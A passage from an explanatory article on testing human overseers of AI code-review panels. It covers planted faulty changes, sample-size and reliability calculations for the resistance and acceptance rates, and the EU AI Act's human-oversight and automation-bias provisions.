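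Fake-looking tests could be a bigger problem with AI panels, because an overseer might learn to recognise the style of a scripted wrong verdict. A company could avoid this by reusing real mistakes. If all three reviewers once passed a change that later caused double refunds, their original replies would make a realistic test for engineers who hadn't heard about the incident. The company would have to keep the planted change from reaching customers if the overseer approved it. It should also keep some tests unannounced, since screeners may assume that a bag is harmless once the machine reports that it planted nothing.

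### How many planted cases a test needs

Suppose a company wants to know whether a new design raises RSR from 40% to 65%. By the usual standards, it needs an 80% chance of detecting a difference that large and accepts a 5% risk of a false positive. The number of cases for each design is:

(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.40 × 0.60 + 0.65 × 0.35) / (0.65 − 0.40)² ≈ 59

The first bracket depends on the chance of a false positive and the chance of missing a real difference. The second adds up the random variation in the two rates, and the last is the squared difference between those rates. Detecting a smaller improvement takes a much larger test. Telling a 40% rate from a 50% rate, for example, takes about 385 cases per design.

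A case counts towards RSR only if the overseer's first judgement was right. If overseers spot 80% of the planted faults before seeing the AI verdicts, the company has to plant about 74 cases per design to get 59 usable ones.

The formula also holds only if the cases are independent, and they aren't if the same few people judge all of them. Many of Asch's subjects either never gave in or nearly always did, so ten answers from one person give less information than one answer each from ten people. If each overseer judges ten usable cases and the correlation between answers from the same person is 0.3, the company needs 3.7 times as many cases, or about 218 cases and 22 overseers per design.

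Comparing individual overseers takes more cases per person. Buser and colleagues measured reliability, the share of the variation in screeners' scores that reflects real differences between them rather than chance. About 100 planted images per screener gave a reliability of 0.7, enough for a first impression. They recommend at least 0.8 when a score has consequences, such as compulsory training, and reaching that level took 214 images on average. If overseers vary as much as screeners do, a test with 20 cases would have a reliability of only about 0.3, which is too low to justify disciplining anyone.

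The tests also have to include cases where the AI reviewers are right. If the reviewers were wrong in every planted case, an overseer who objected to everything would get a perfect score, and overseers who recognised the tests would learn to object. Buser and colleagues couldn't measure false alarms, because the airport's system didn't separate them from rejections for other reasons, such as too much liquid.

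Measuring the loss in RAIR can take even more work than measuring the gain in RSR. To detect a fall from 59% to 37%, as in Tsuchiya and Baba's dating task, a company needs about 77 cases per design in which the AI is right and the overseer was wrong at first. If overseers wrongly object to 30% of safe changes, it has to show them about 257 safe changes per design to get those cases. Everyday work provides plenty of safe changes, so the company only has to record the overseers' first answers and confirm afterwards that the changes were safe.

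### What the EU AI Act requires

The European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk AI systems. Under the European Commission's *Article 14*, which reproduces the text as of July 2026, providers must supply these systems in a way that enables overseers to keep in mind that they may trust the output too readily, a tendency the Act calls automation bias. Overseers must also be able to disregard or reverse the output and to halt the system with a stop button or something similar.

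Awareness is a weak protection. Clinicians who had been warned that an AI system was unreliable still followed its wrong advice on chest X-rays, and Raemer's workshop didn't make anaesthetists speak up more. *Automation bias in the AI Act*, a legal analysis, argues that by focusing on providers, the Act doesn't adequately address design and context as causes of the bias. A provider can warn overseers about over-reliance, but the employer decides whether an engineer has ten minutes or an hour to review each change. Article 14 also doesn't mention under-reliance or what happens when several AI systems agree.

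The Act is stricter about systems that identify people remotely, for example by their faces. Nobody may act on a match unless at least two competent people have separately verified and confirmed it, so one person's doubt is enough to prevent action. EU or national lawmakers can waive this requirement for police, border control, migration and asylum if they consider it disproportionate.

The duties for high-risk systems don't apply yet. According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026), an amendment postponed them to 2 December 2027 for systems with sensitive uses that the Act lists, such as hiring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices. An AI reviewer that checks an online shop's code probably belongs to neither group, so these protections would be voluntary for the engineer's employer.
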